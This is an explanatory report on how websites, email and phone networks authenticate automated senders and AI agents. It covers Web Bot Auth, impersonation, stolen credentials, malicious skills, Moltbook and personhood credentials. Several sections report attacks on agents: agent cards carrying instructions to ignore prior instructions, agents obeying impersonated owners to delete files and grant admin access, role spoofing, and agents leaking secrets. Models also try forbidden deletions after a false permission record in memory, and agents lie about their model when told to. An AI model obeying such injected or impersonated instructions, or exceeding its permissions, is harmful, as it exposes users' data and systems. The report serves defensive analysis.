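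Attestation can also provide some evidence about behaviour. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites systems that run safety or fairness tests inside a protected area, so that the signed result is tied to one exact model and nobody can alter the score. The result covers only the situations tested. A company could also attest that a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions, examines every purchase before the agent makes it. For Ana's airline, a guardrail that enforces price limits would probably be more useful than the model's name, but only if the guardrail received Ana's €50 limit.

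## How do websites, email and telephone networks check automated senders?

Most websites have no arrangement with the companies whose agents visit them. If Ana's assistant compares fares on forty airline sites, most of those sites will get only an ordinary web request, without a delegation token or a signed report from a processor, and must use that request to decide whether to answer. For decades, websites have relied mainly on the name the program gives and the address it connects from.

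### Names and addresses that prove little

A web request normally includes a line of text called the User-Agent, in which the program names itself, but it can write anything there. *Businesses struggle to identify AI agent traffic*, from DataDome, which sells bot detection, reports 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of a Meta crawler (a program that collects web pages) and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's.

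The User-Agent is awkward for honest agents too. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent may run inside an ordinary browser and need to present itself as that browser so that pages display properly. Other agents seem to blend in by choice. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six used a User-Agent like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Only seven of the 30 published both a stable User-Agent and a list of their IP addresses.

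An IP address, the number to which a site sends its reply, is harder to fake, because a sender who gives a false one never receives the reply. But it is weak evidence of who is using it. Many agents run on rented cloud computers, where several customers may share an address and the cloud company may later reassign it. A deployer can buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

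The assistant's company could instead share a password with every site. That is practical for a few partners but not for the whole web, and replacing a leaked password becomes harder as more sites hold it. Since both sides know the password, neither can prove to anyone else which of them wrote a request.

### A signature on each request

Web Bot Auth replaces the shared secret with a digital signature. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted Meunier and Major's text on 1 September 2026, though it is still a draft.

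The deployer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain. Its agent then adds three headers (lines of information that come before a request's content). In the draft's sample request, they contain:

| Header | Sample contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | signer.example.com | Where to find the public key |
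| Signature-Input | Signed parts: the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry. Created: 1700000000. Expires: 1700011111. Also a key ID and the tag "web-bot-auth" | What the signature covers, for how long, and which key made it |
| Signature | A string of characters | The signature itself |

The site that receives the request, or a company that filters traffic for it, checks it as follows:

1. It reads the three headers and can discard any signature with a different tag.
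2. It looks for a stored key with that ID from signer.example.com. If it has none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key.
4. It checks that the signature hasn't expired.
5. It applies its own policy to that directory address, for example by allowing, slowing or blocking the agent.

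The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on their own domain and sends the airline a request that correctly names that domain, and the airline stores the key. The attacker then signs another request with the same key but names the assistant's company in the Signature-Agent header. If the airline looks up keys only by ID, it finds the attacker's key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the company. The company can't detect this, because nobody fetched its directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up keys by both address and ID.

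The site records the directory's address rather than the key, so the company can replace its keys without losing its history. But the company can't revoke a stolen key immediately. It can only remove the key from the directory and wait for sites to fetch a new copy. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 86,400 seconds, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day.

### What a copied signature can do

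The times in the sample request are counts of seconds, and they are 11,111 seconds apart, or about three hours and five minutes. Anyone who gets a copy of the headers during that time, for instance from a carelessly stored log, can attach them to new requests to the same site. How much harm this does depends on what the agent signed:

| Signed parts | What a thief can send until the signature expires |
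|---|---|
| The site's name, as in the sample | Any request to that site |
| The site's name, method and path | The same kind of request to the same page, with different search terms or content |
| The site's name, method, full address and a hash of the content | Only a repeat of the same request |

The method is the kind of request, such as GET to read a page or POST to submit a form, and the path identifies the page. Suppose the booking agent reads a page of Saturday fares. If it signed only the airline's name, a thief could reuse the signature to submit requests to hold 200 seats. If it also signed the method and path, the thief could only read the fares page. Either way, the thief would pass as the assistant's company, but would also have to steal Ana's token to be logged in as her.

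Signing the method and path doesn't protect the contents of a form, so a thief could resubmit Ana's flight change with a different flight. The agent can prevent this by also signing a hash of the contents, but the draft makes that optional because most automated requests only read pages.

Signatures can also expire sooner. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check for reused nonces. Checking nonces would catch a replay within that minute, but all the servers handling a site's traffic would need to share a constantly updated record of used nonces.

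### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and they acknowledge its limits. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key published at a certain address signed the text. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A deployer whose agent misbehaves can abandon the agent's address and set up another.

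Ana's airline would still need a delegation token to learn about her €50 limit. Cloudflare acknowledges the problem in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server.

Extra signatures don't solve this. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent visits a site through a rented browser on another company's computer, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can tell that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

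A missing signature is even less informative, because the sender could be a person, an honest agent whose deployer hasn't adopted the protocol, or an agent trying to hide. Some deployers may also have good reasons not to name themselves, and the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) is one attempt to accommodate them.

### Who signs and who checks

ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. Several large companies have since joined it:

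| Company | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Amazon | Requests from the browser it rents to agent developers, by default |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Meta | Some requests from its Muse assistant and one crawler, since about 12 October 2026 |

Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed Meta's signatures in web traffic; Meta had not announced them. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Segura called the number of signed requests relatively small and gave no percentage. Google isn't relying on signatures yet and advises sites to keep IP addresses, User-Agents and related checks as their main method, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*.

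More companies can check signatures than the amount of signed traffic might suggest. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, all of which handle traffic for other companies' sites. DataDome checks them too, as does the fraud-prevention company Seon, according to Biometric Update. A site that uses one of these services may not need to build its own signature checks. Visa and Mastercard have also based agent payment schemes on these signatures.

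Amazon's signatures, like a shared API key, currently don't let a site tell which customer's agent sent a request. Rijo reports that Amazon's service signs with its own key and that separate keys for customers are only planned.

### Email has the longest record

Email had the same problem long before agents did, because anyone could write any sender's address on a message. Mail providers now combine three checks:

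- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server compares the sender's IP address with the list. Forwarded mail often fails, because it arrives from the forwarder's address.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server signs the message, and the receiving server finds the public key in the domain's DNS records. The signature survives forwarding unless somebody changes the signed text, as mailing lists often do by adding a footer.
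- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the domain in the visible "From" line has to match the one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails.

DMARC is necessary because a fraudster could otherwise pass the first two checks with their own domain while showing the reader a bank's address.

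In February 2024, Google began requiring all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. It later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. The rule clearly got senders to authenticate their mail, but spammers can also buy a domain and set up its records. Cloudflare, which sells email filtering, reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed at least one of the checks.

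A pass is therefore weak evidence that a message is wanted. If 95% of wanted mail also passes, a pass multiplies the odds that a message is wanted by 0.95/0.89, or about 1.07. A failure is stronger evidence that a message is unwanted, because it multiplies those odds by 0.11/0.05, or 2.2.

Attackers can replay signed emails, as they can web requests, so a fraudulent message can carry a trusted company's genuine signature. In April 2025, attackers registered an application with Google and put their own text in its name. Google's systems included the name in an automatic security alert, signed the alert and sent it to the attackers, who forwarded it to their victims with the signature intact.

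### Signed telephone calls

In the United States, telephone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to combat false caller numbers. The caller's carrier signs a short record that contains both telephone numbers, the time and a level of assurance. The recipient's carrier checks the signature before the phone rings. Because the record includes the recipient's number, someone who steals it can't reuse it to call somebody else. This protection is stricter than the minimum in Web Bot Auth.

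The carrier chooses one of three levels, which the industry calls attestation levels:

| Level | What the caller's carrier asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number |
| C | It is passing on a call from elsewhere and can't vouch for the caller |

Even level A says nothing about whether the call is honest or wanted. A fraudster who rents a number legitimately can qualify for it.

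The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, required large carriers to sign calls on their internet-based networks from the end of June 2021. Many calls still lose their signatures when they cross older equipment. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found in 2024 that fewer than half of calls were still signed when they reached the recipient's carrier. It has also found signed robocalls (automated calls), some of them at level A.

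Robocalls are still common. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, though these totals include wanted calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over roughly the same period. But regulators were also pursuing carriers that let illegal calls through, and phone companies were blocking more calls, so the signatures may have contributed little to the decline.

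A deceptive call can get the best rating, level A. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them. The carrier Lingo Telecom signed thousands of the calls at level A without properly checking that its customer had the right to use the number. Lingo paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case, and the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

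### When the caller's voice is artificial

In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using such a voice to call a mobile phone or a home, except in emergencies and for some exempt calls. The message must begin by stating who is responsible for the call. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

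These rules hold a person or business responsible, but don't require the caller to say that the voice is artificial. The FCC proposed adding that requirement in August 2024. The ruling's authority also became less certain in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act.

If Ana's assistant phoned another traveller's mobile to swap seats, it would probably need that person's consent first. It would probably not need consent to call a hotel's ordinary business landline, so the receptionist might have no warning that an agent was calling.

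### A name is only the start of a reputation

Google authenticates bulk senders and separately checks their conduct. It tells them to keep the share of their messages that Gmail users report as spam below 0.3%. Authentication lets Google fairly count those reports against a domain, because otherwise anyone could have sent the mail. The domain's reputation, good or bad, also depends on users reporting spam and Google tracking the reports.

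Cloudflare applies the same two tests to web traffic. To get its "Verified" status, a bot must identify itself honestly, by a signature or one of the older methods, and must not abuse its access. For example, it must obey robots.txt, the file in which a site tells bots which pages to avoid. Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its verified list because of how Perplexity's bots behaved. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. Web Bot Auth wouldn't necessarily have settled the dispute, because a company can sign some requests and send others unsigned.

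Cloudflare used to let all Verified bots through by default, but Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026) reports that access now depends on the type of bot and the site owner's policy. Since 15 September 2026, new sites have blocked agents from pages with advertising by default, so an agent that proves whose it is can still be blocked.

In October, Cloudflare announced in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that it would keep checking whether Verified bots respect sites' wishes. Bots that ignore robots.txt or requests to slow down will drop to a lower trust band, and site owners will choose the lowest band they accept, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (2026). Cloudflare has not set a start date.

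These systems work only if a bad reputation is hard to escape. Domains and phone numbers are cheap, so a sender with a poor record can start again under a new name. Sites can give new names little trust, but this also penalises honest newcomers, such as a small company that has just launched a travel assistant. Shared names cause a different problem. As long as Amazon signs for all its customers with one key, a site that blocks the key because of one customer's agent also blocks the other customers' agents.

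## How are agents impersonated, and how often does it work?

An impostor can exploit a well-known agent's good reputation by putting its name in a web request, publishing a false agent card, using a stolen credential or offering users a lookalike tool. A person can also pose as an agent. Researchers have counted many attempts but know much less about how often they succeed, and several of the best-known figures come from companies that sell protection.

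### Forged names in web traffic

One widely repeated figure is that forged agent identities got through on roughly 80% of tested sites, as Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) puts it. The number comes from DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, and DataDome (2026) dates its publication to February. The company sent 698,214 websites a request under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for somebody. 79.7% of the sites let the request through, and 17.8% stopped it. OpenAI publishes the addresses that the real program uses, so the sites could have spotted the forgery. (The report also has a different 80%, the share of AI agents that don't identify themselves in a way sites can check.)

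A test by DataDome, which sells bot detection, doesn't establish the company's conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a real agent from an attacker. DataDome sent requests under a forged name but reports no comparison request without it. Many of these sites probably show their public pages to anyone, so the name may have made no difference. A better test would send each site the same request twice, once as ChatGPT and once as an unknown bot, and count the sites that admitted only the first.

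Other studies measure how much traffic under a crawler's name is forged. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded visits to 36 institutional websites and found 18 bots that others may have impersonated. Two security companies, HUMAN Security and DataDome, studied their customers' traffic, and DataDome published its results in *The AI Traffic Report* (2026).

| Source | Sample | Forged share |
|---|---|---|
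| Kim and colleagues | 36 websites over 40 days | Possibly 33 of 9,103 Googlebot visits (0.4%) and 381 of 15,132 Baiduspider visits (2.5%) |
| HUMAN Security | Customers in several industries and regions | 5.7% of requests under AI crawlers' names |
| DataDome | Customers' traffic in February 2026 | Nearly 2.4% for PerplexityBot, the highest rate of any AI agent |

These shares are fairly low, though the academic figures may leave out forgeries that a filter blocked before they reached the websites.

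Some impostors use the names of AI companies' crawlers to look for files of passwords and keys, which a real crawler has no use for. GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded such requests from 824 addresses between 28 July and 23 August 2026. They used six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Their version of Anthropic's crawler name matched the real one exactly. Another of the names, Google-Extended, doesn't belong to any crawler. Publishers write it in robots.txt to opt out of AI training, so all 263,849 sessions that used it were forgeries. GreyNoise doesn't know whether any site returned a file.

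None of the 824 addresses was on the companies' published lists, so a simple address check would have caught all of this traffic. Signed requests allow a similar check for agents without fixed addresses. But a missing signature doesn't prove forgery, since many legitimate agents don't sign their requests.

Checking a request's source address or signature does not help when an attacker gets the real agent to send the request, because the address will be right and the signature could be valid. DataDome reports that attackers have used ChatGPT's systems to attack a website's database, and Meta's crawler to look for weaknesses.

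### False agent cards

Public agent cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 cards for the A2A protocol. They consider attackers who publish a false card on their own domain and attackers who break into a company's domain and replace its card. Both can exaggerate what the agent does. They can also manipulate an agent that reads the card, for example by including text that tells it to ignore its instructions and choose this provider.

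A signature exposes a replaced agent card if the attacker controls the website but not the signing key, and if the reader knows which key to expect. A public log of registrations, like the one in the Agent Name Service, lets a company notice an entry that somebody else made in its name.

Even a properly signed card can be false, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker that has a language model read each card before an agent does. When they added manipulations to real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. At those rates, if one card in 100 were manipulated, the checker would flag about 168 harmless cards and 97 manipulated ones in every 10,000. On 260 invented cards, the nine models tested caught between 25.8% and 92.3%.

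### Agents that believe false claims

Agents also have to judge who is talking to them. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents often rely on the conversation and on descriptions of each other's roles to identify each other, with no cryptographic check.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent checked the account number behind the name and detected the fraud. In a new channel, it accepted the false name and complied when told to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access. That is a single case, but *ClawSafety* (2026) measured the same weakness on a small scale. When an email with hostile instructions seemed to come from a named colleague, the agent leaked secrets 40 times out of 40.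 When job titles replaced the names, it did so 19 times out of 40, so it seems to have treated a familiar name as proof of the sender's identity.

Models differ widely in how often they act on false claims of authority. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested such claims on 46 models from six companies between June and August 2026. Anthropic's models carried out no forbidden actions in more than 2,400 trials under standard conditions, although a subtler attack succeeded against them. In another test, the agent wasn't allowed to delete files, but its memory contained a false record of temporary extra permissions. GPT-4.1-mini tried to delete the file in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three of 50 and GPT-5.5 in none. Impersonation didn't cause every failure in these tests, since GPT-4.1-nano broke its rules in 82% of trials even without a false claim.

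Recent models can still mistake other text for their user's instructions. In one test in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), an attack that exploited this confusion succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

Most of these tests used people, emails or stored text as the impostor, so they provide little direct evidence about agents that deceive other agents. The defence against an agent impostor is much the same. Software outside the model should check the signature or account number and refuse forbidden actions, even if the model has been fooled. An impostor might still persuade the agent to misuse permissions it already has.

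### Stolen credentials

A thief with a copy of an agent's secret passes authentication just as the agent would, so checking the same secret more carefully can't tell them apart.

A single leak can expose many agents to impersonation, as happened at Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that its researchers found within minutes that anybody could read and change the site's database. The database contained access tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Some of the agents' private messages contained keys for OpenAI accounts, so the leak put those accounts at risk too. Moltbook fixed the database within hours of Wiz's warning. Nobody knows how many of the 1.5 million agents, if any, were impersonated.

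Keys that can't be copied would prevent this kind of theft. A security chip can sign messages without releasing the key, so a thief can't use a leaked database or a stolen file to sign elsewhere. But an attacker who takes over the machine, or hijacks the agent with a prompt injection, can have the chip sign requests for as long as the access lasts. Public logs can reveal a credential that an authority issued to the wrong party, but they don't reveal theft, because a stolen credential's entry is genuine.

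Once a thief has a working credential, the remaining defences are monitoring, revocation and limits on what the credential permits. The limits apply even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose the booking agent's token for Ana's trip is good for one flight of up to $300 and expires at 2:30. A thief who steals it at 2:10 has 20 minutes to use it. If the company's agents all shared one API key instead, a thief who stole it could change any customer's booking until somebody replaced the key.

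Monitoring has to detect a stolen token by how it is used, because the token itself looks valid. A request for 200 seats would be suspicious if the token is normally used to buy one, but a thief who buys one flight may look like any other customer.

An agent's behaviour can also reveal its model. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that identify the model behind an attack. When the researchers told agents to lie about their model, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, but their behaviour still revealed the right model in 77% of the runs in which they lied. The researchers weren't studying stolen credentials. A company might use a similar method to notice that a thief was using its agent's credential, but only if the thief used a different model.

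A platform can revoke stolen tokens only after somebody discovers the theft, and doing so can disconnect every agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook cancelled every agent's token after the breach, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

### Lookalike tools

Some victims install the impostor themselves. Many agents can use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that add an ability, such as reading invoices. A skill usually runs with all of the user's access to the computer.

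For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public directories in January 2026. Automatic screening flagged 4,287, which the researchers ran in isolation. They examined the ones that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630 of the whole collection. A single actor made 54.1% of the malicious skills, using templates to imitate known brands. The directories removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The true number may be higher, because the researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that passed the first screening.

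*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a larger campaign on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill there. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills had names that resembled those of popular ones, and they stole browser passwords and keys for AI services. The attackers also inflated the download counts and ratings, so we can't tell from the counts how many people the campaign fooled.

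Removing a malicious skill may not get rid of it for long. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, found that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors.

Names are confusing even when nobody is impersonating anyone. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) looked at packages that connect agents to outside tools and found 408 groups of packages with the same basic name but different additions, such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers may be honest, but a user can't tell from the name which package is official.

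A marketplace could require publishers to sign their skills with a key tied to a verified domain, and could keep a public log where companies can check for skills published in their name. A fraudster could still register a lookalike domain. Restricting what a skill can read would limit the damage. Short-lived tokens would soon be useless to a thief, but the browser passwords that the ClawHub skills stole don't expire on their own.

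### People posing as agents

Moltbook was meant for agents only, and its posts about consciousness and a new religion attracted worldwide attention. But Wiz found that the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI system, and a person could post through an agent's account with a simple web request. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) traced 7,179 spam posts on 31 January to two accounts that one person probably controlled, and 4,999 of those posts appeared within one minute.

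Moltbook added a test in early February. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), it gives an account five minutes to solve an arithmetic problem written in garbled text. 10a Labs points out that a person can solve it by hand or give it to a language model. Agents can also fail it. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that Moltbook briefly suspended an account called eudaemon_0 for failing the test, although the account had almost certainly been running automatically, averaging a comment every two and a half minutes for eleven days.

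Li tried to separate people from agents by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post fairly evenly. Li calculated a coefficient of variation (CoV) for each account:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 20 hours give about 1.5. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

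The exact shares are not very reliable. Li did not know the true status of any account, and had to leave out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. An agent may post irregularly because it finds nothing to say at some wake-ups, and a person can post on a schedule.

Li's main check on the method was the outage that followed the breach, but the results conflict. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage were irregular, which suggests that people returned first, but elsewhere writes that autonomous agents resumed before people did. The timing is also doubtful, because Li says the site went offline at 17:35 on 31 January, while 10a Labs recorded posts as late as 20:53 that evening.

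People could post as agents, but nobody has reliably measured how many did. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity up to 29 March, couldn't distinguish autonomous accounts from those that people directed or operated.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The Decoder quotes a Meta executive describing a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a link could show who is responsible for an account, but not who wrote a post. A signature wouldn't show that either, since the owner can often use the agent's key. Attestation could show that a particular program sent the post, but the owner may have told the program what to write.

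This hardly matters to Ana's airline, because she is responsible for a booking whether she or her agent typed it. It matters much more to researchers who want to use a site like Moltbook to study how agents behave when nobody is directing them.

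## Can a site know that a real person stands behind an agent?

Most websites have the opposite problem from Moltbook's, because they want to stop software from passing as a person. Since the early 2000s they have relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave eight AI models ten kinds of CAPTCHA, such as copying distorted text, sliding a jigsaw piece into place and clicking icons in the right order. Each model had to click, type and drag on a web page as a user would. Three of the strongest had these success rates:

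| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Page with distracting content | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder versions of five kinds | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Eight kinds, with clicks and drags also checked | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The last row is the most encouraging for websites. A right answer counted only if the movements leading to it were consistent with a genuine attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8% on the same eight kinds of puzzle. New puzzles can also still distinguish people from agents. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people passed on the first try 98.8% of the time, while the agents mostly failed.

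But developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these tests. An agent that succeeds 23.8% of the time also needs only about four tries on average. The site can limit tries only if it can recognise the same visitor each time, which is hard if the agent keeps changing its address. A bot that can't solve a puzzle can also send it to a paid worker, at a price that *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts at a fraction of a cent.

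Even a perfect CAPTCHA would only tell humans from bots, and that distinction matters less than it used to. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that sites want some bots and don't want some humans. Ana's airline may be happy to serve her booking agent but not a person guessing other customers' passwords. A CAPTCHA also shows only that somebody was present at one moment, and Ana uses an agent so that she doesn't have to be. If 1,000 agents each ask the airline to hold seats, it would like to know whether they act for 1,000 customers or for one reseller.

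### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real and unique person without revealing who they are. The proposal relies on their claim that AI systems can't pass as people offline or forge advanced cryptography. Somebody therefore has to check at enrolment, directly or through a document such as a passport, that the applicant exists in the physical world.

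The proposal has two main requirements. First, each issuer gives a person at most one credential and makes holders periodically renew it or prove themselves again, so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. Second, the credential produces a different pseudonym for each site. The airline would see the same pseudonym whenever Ana came back, and a hotel would see another. Cryptography keeps the two sites from matching the pseudonyms, even if they and the issuer pool their records. If the airline suspended Ana's pseudonym, she couldn't use the same credential to sign up again.

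The limit applies per issuer because Adler and colleagues don't want a single institution to decide who counts as a person online. This loosens the limit, since one person can open up to k × L accounts on a site that accepts k issuers and allows L accounts per credential. With five issuers and one account per credential, a person could open five accounts, which is a nuisance but far fewer than the thousands a bot network needs.

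A personhood credential wouldn't help the airline recover its €400, because it can't bill or sue a pseudonym. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that some sites will need to verify exactly who an agent's principal is.

### How an issuer checks that somebody is new

The easiest check uses a government document. An issuer could accept a passport or tax number and refuse any number it has already seen. The government has already done most of the identity checking, but checking documents remotely is unreliable. AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and fraudsters can buy photographs of real people with their passports. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to keep one that an issuer accepts.

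The best-known biometric check belongs to World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI and developed by Tools for Humanity. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the image into a code, which World uses to create a credential called a World ID. Applicants don't need a document, but they must be at least 18 and able to reach an Orb.

Checking uniqueness is harder than unlocking a phone, because the system has to compare a newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose it mistook one person for another once in a billion comparisons (an invented rate). It would turn away about 2% of genuine newcomers with 20 million people enrolled, and 63% with a billion. A stricter standard for declaring a match would reduce these errors but let more people enrol twice.

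Social vouching relies on existing members to confirm that they know the applicant, so it needs no document or scanner. However, a few dishonest members can vouch for people who don't exist, and these fake members can then vouch for others. The coordinated fake reviewers on the ERC-8004 registries show how readily people build such networks when accounts are cheap. Vouching also excludes people who know no members, such as recent migrants.

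Adler and colleagues would let people choose among these methods, so that someone excluded by one can use another. This also helps attackers, who will go to whichever accepted issuer is easiest to fool.

### Lending the credential to an agent

In March 2026, World released a trial version of AgentKit, a set of tools for lending a World ID to an agent. It builds on x402, a protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets programs make small payments to websites. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* explains why payments alone don't solve the reseller problem, which is that one operator can fund any number of agents. With AgentKit, the process would be:

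1. Ana gets a World ID. The highest level of verification requires an iris scan.
2. She registers her assistant as an agent that acts for her.
3. The assistant visits a site, which asks for a payment, proof of a unique person, or both.
4. The assistant presents the proof. The site doesn't learn Ana's name, but can recognise that her other agents belong to the same person.

Tiago Sada, the product chief of Tools for Humanity, has compared this to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. But a power of attorney normally names the person and specifies what the representative may do, and a World ID does neither.

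The delegation token from South and colleagues needs no biometric, because it links the agent to Ana's ordinary login. On its own, the token ties the agent only to an account, and Ana may have five. But if the login came from an issuer that allowed only one login per tax number, as Adler and colleagues suggest a state could do, the airline could count people much as it could with World.

### What a limit per person can stop

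Suppose the airline lets customers hold up to four seats for a day without paying. A reseller with 1,000 agents can hold 4,000 seats if the limit applies to each agent, but only four if it applies to each person, because the agents then share one allowance.

The reseller could respond by renting 1,000 people's credentials, which brings the total back to 4,000 seats. Whether this pays depends on the rent:

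profit = c × (L × v − r)

Here c is the number of credentials, L the limit per person, v the reseller's gain per seat and r the rent for one credential. If the reseller gains €5 per seat and pays €8 to rent each credential, it makes €12,000. If the airline lowers the limit to one seat, the reseller loses €3,000. However, a family of four can then no longer hold seats together on one person's credential.

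Adler and colleagues expect that wherever a site lets one credential open unlimited accounts, there will be "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them to bots. Nobody has established what a rented credential would cost, but it may not be much, since hundreds of thousands of people in Spain let World scan their eyes for a reward of about €80 in cryptocurrency.

The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, argues that only a biometric check can stop people from sharing a digital identity. Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* reports its reasons: people can pass on a PIN, and Apple and Google now let groups share passkeys, the usual replacement for passwords. A face check would stop a thief who has only Ana's phone. It is much less useful against a willing seller, who can pass the check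 and then authorise the buyer's agent. AgentKit is designed for lending credentials, and a site can't easily tell whether a person has lent one to their own assistant or to a reseller. To detect a reseller, the site would have to notice that 1,000 supposedly separate customers behave alike.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare published a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation, which it developed with Tools for Humanity. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three. The framework would let a site ask for more information about the client when the risk is higher, in four tiers:

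| Tier | What the site receives about the user | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | Judge only the agent as a whole |
| Session | A link between the requests in one session and one instance | Stop that session without affecting the agent's other users |
| Account | A stable identifier, from the deployer or a third party | Recognise or block one account across sessions |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Set limits for each person, whichever agent they use |

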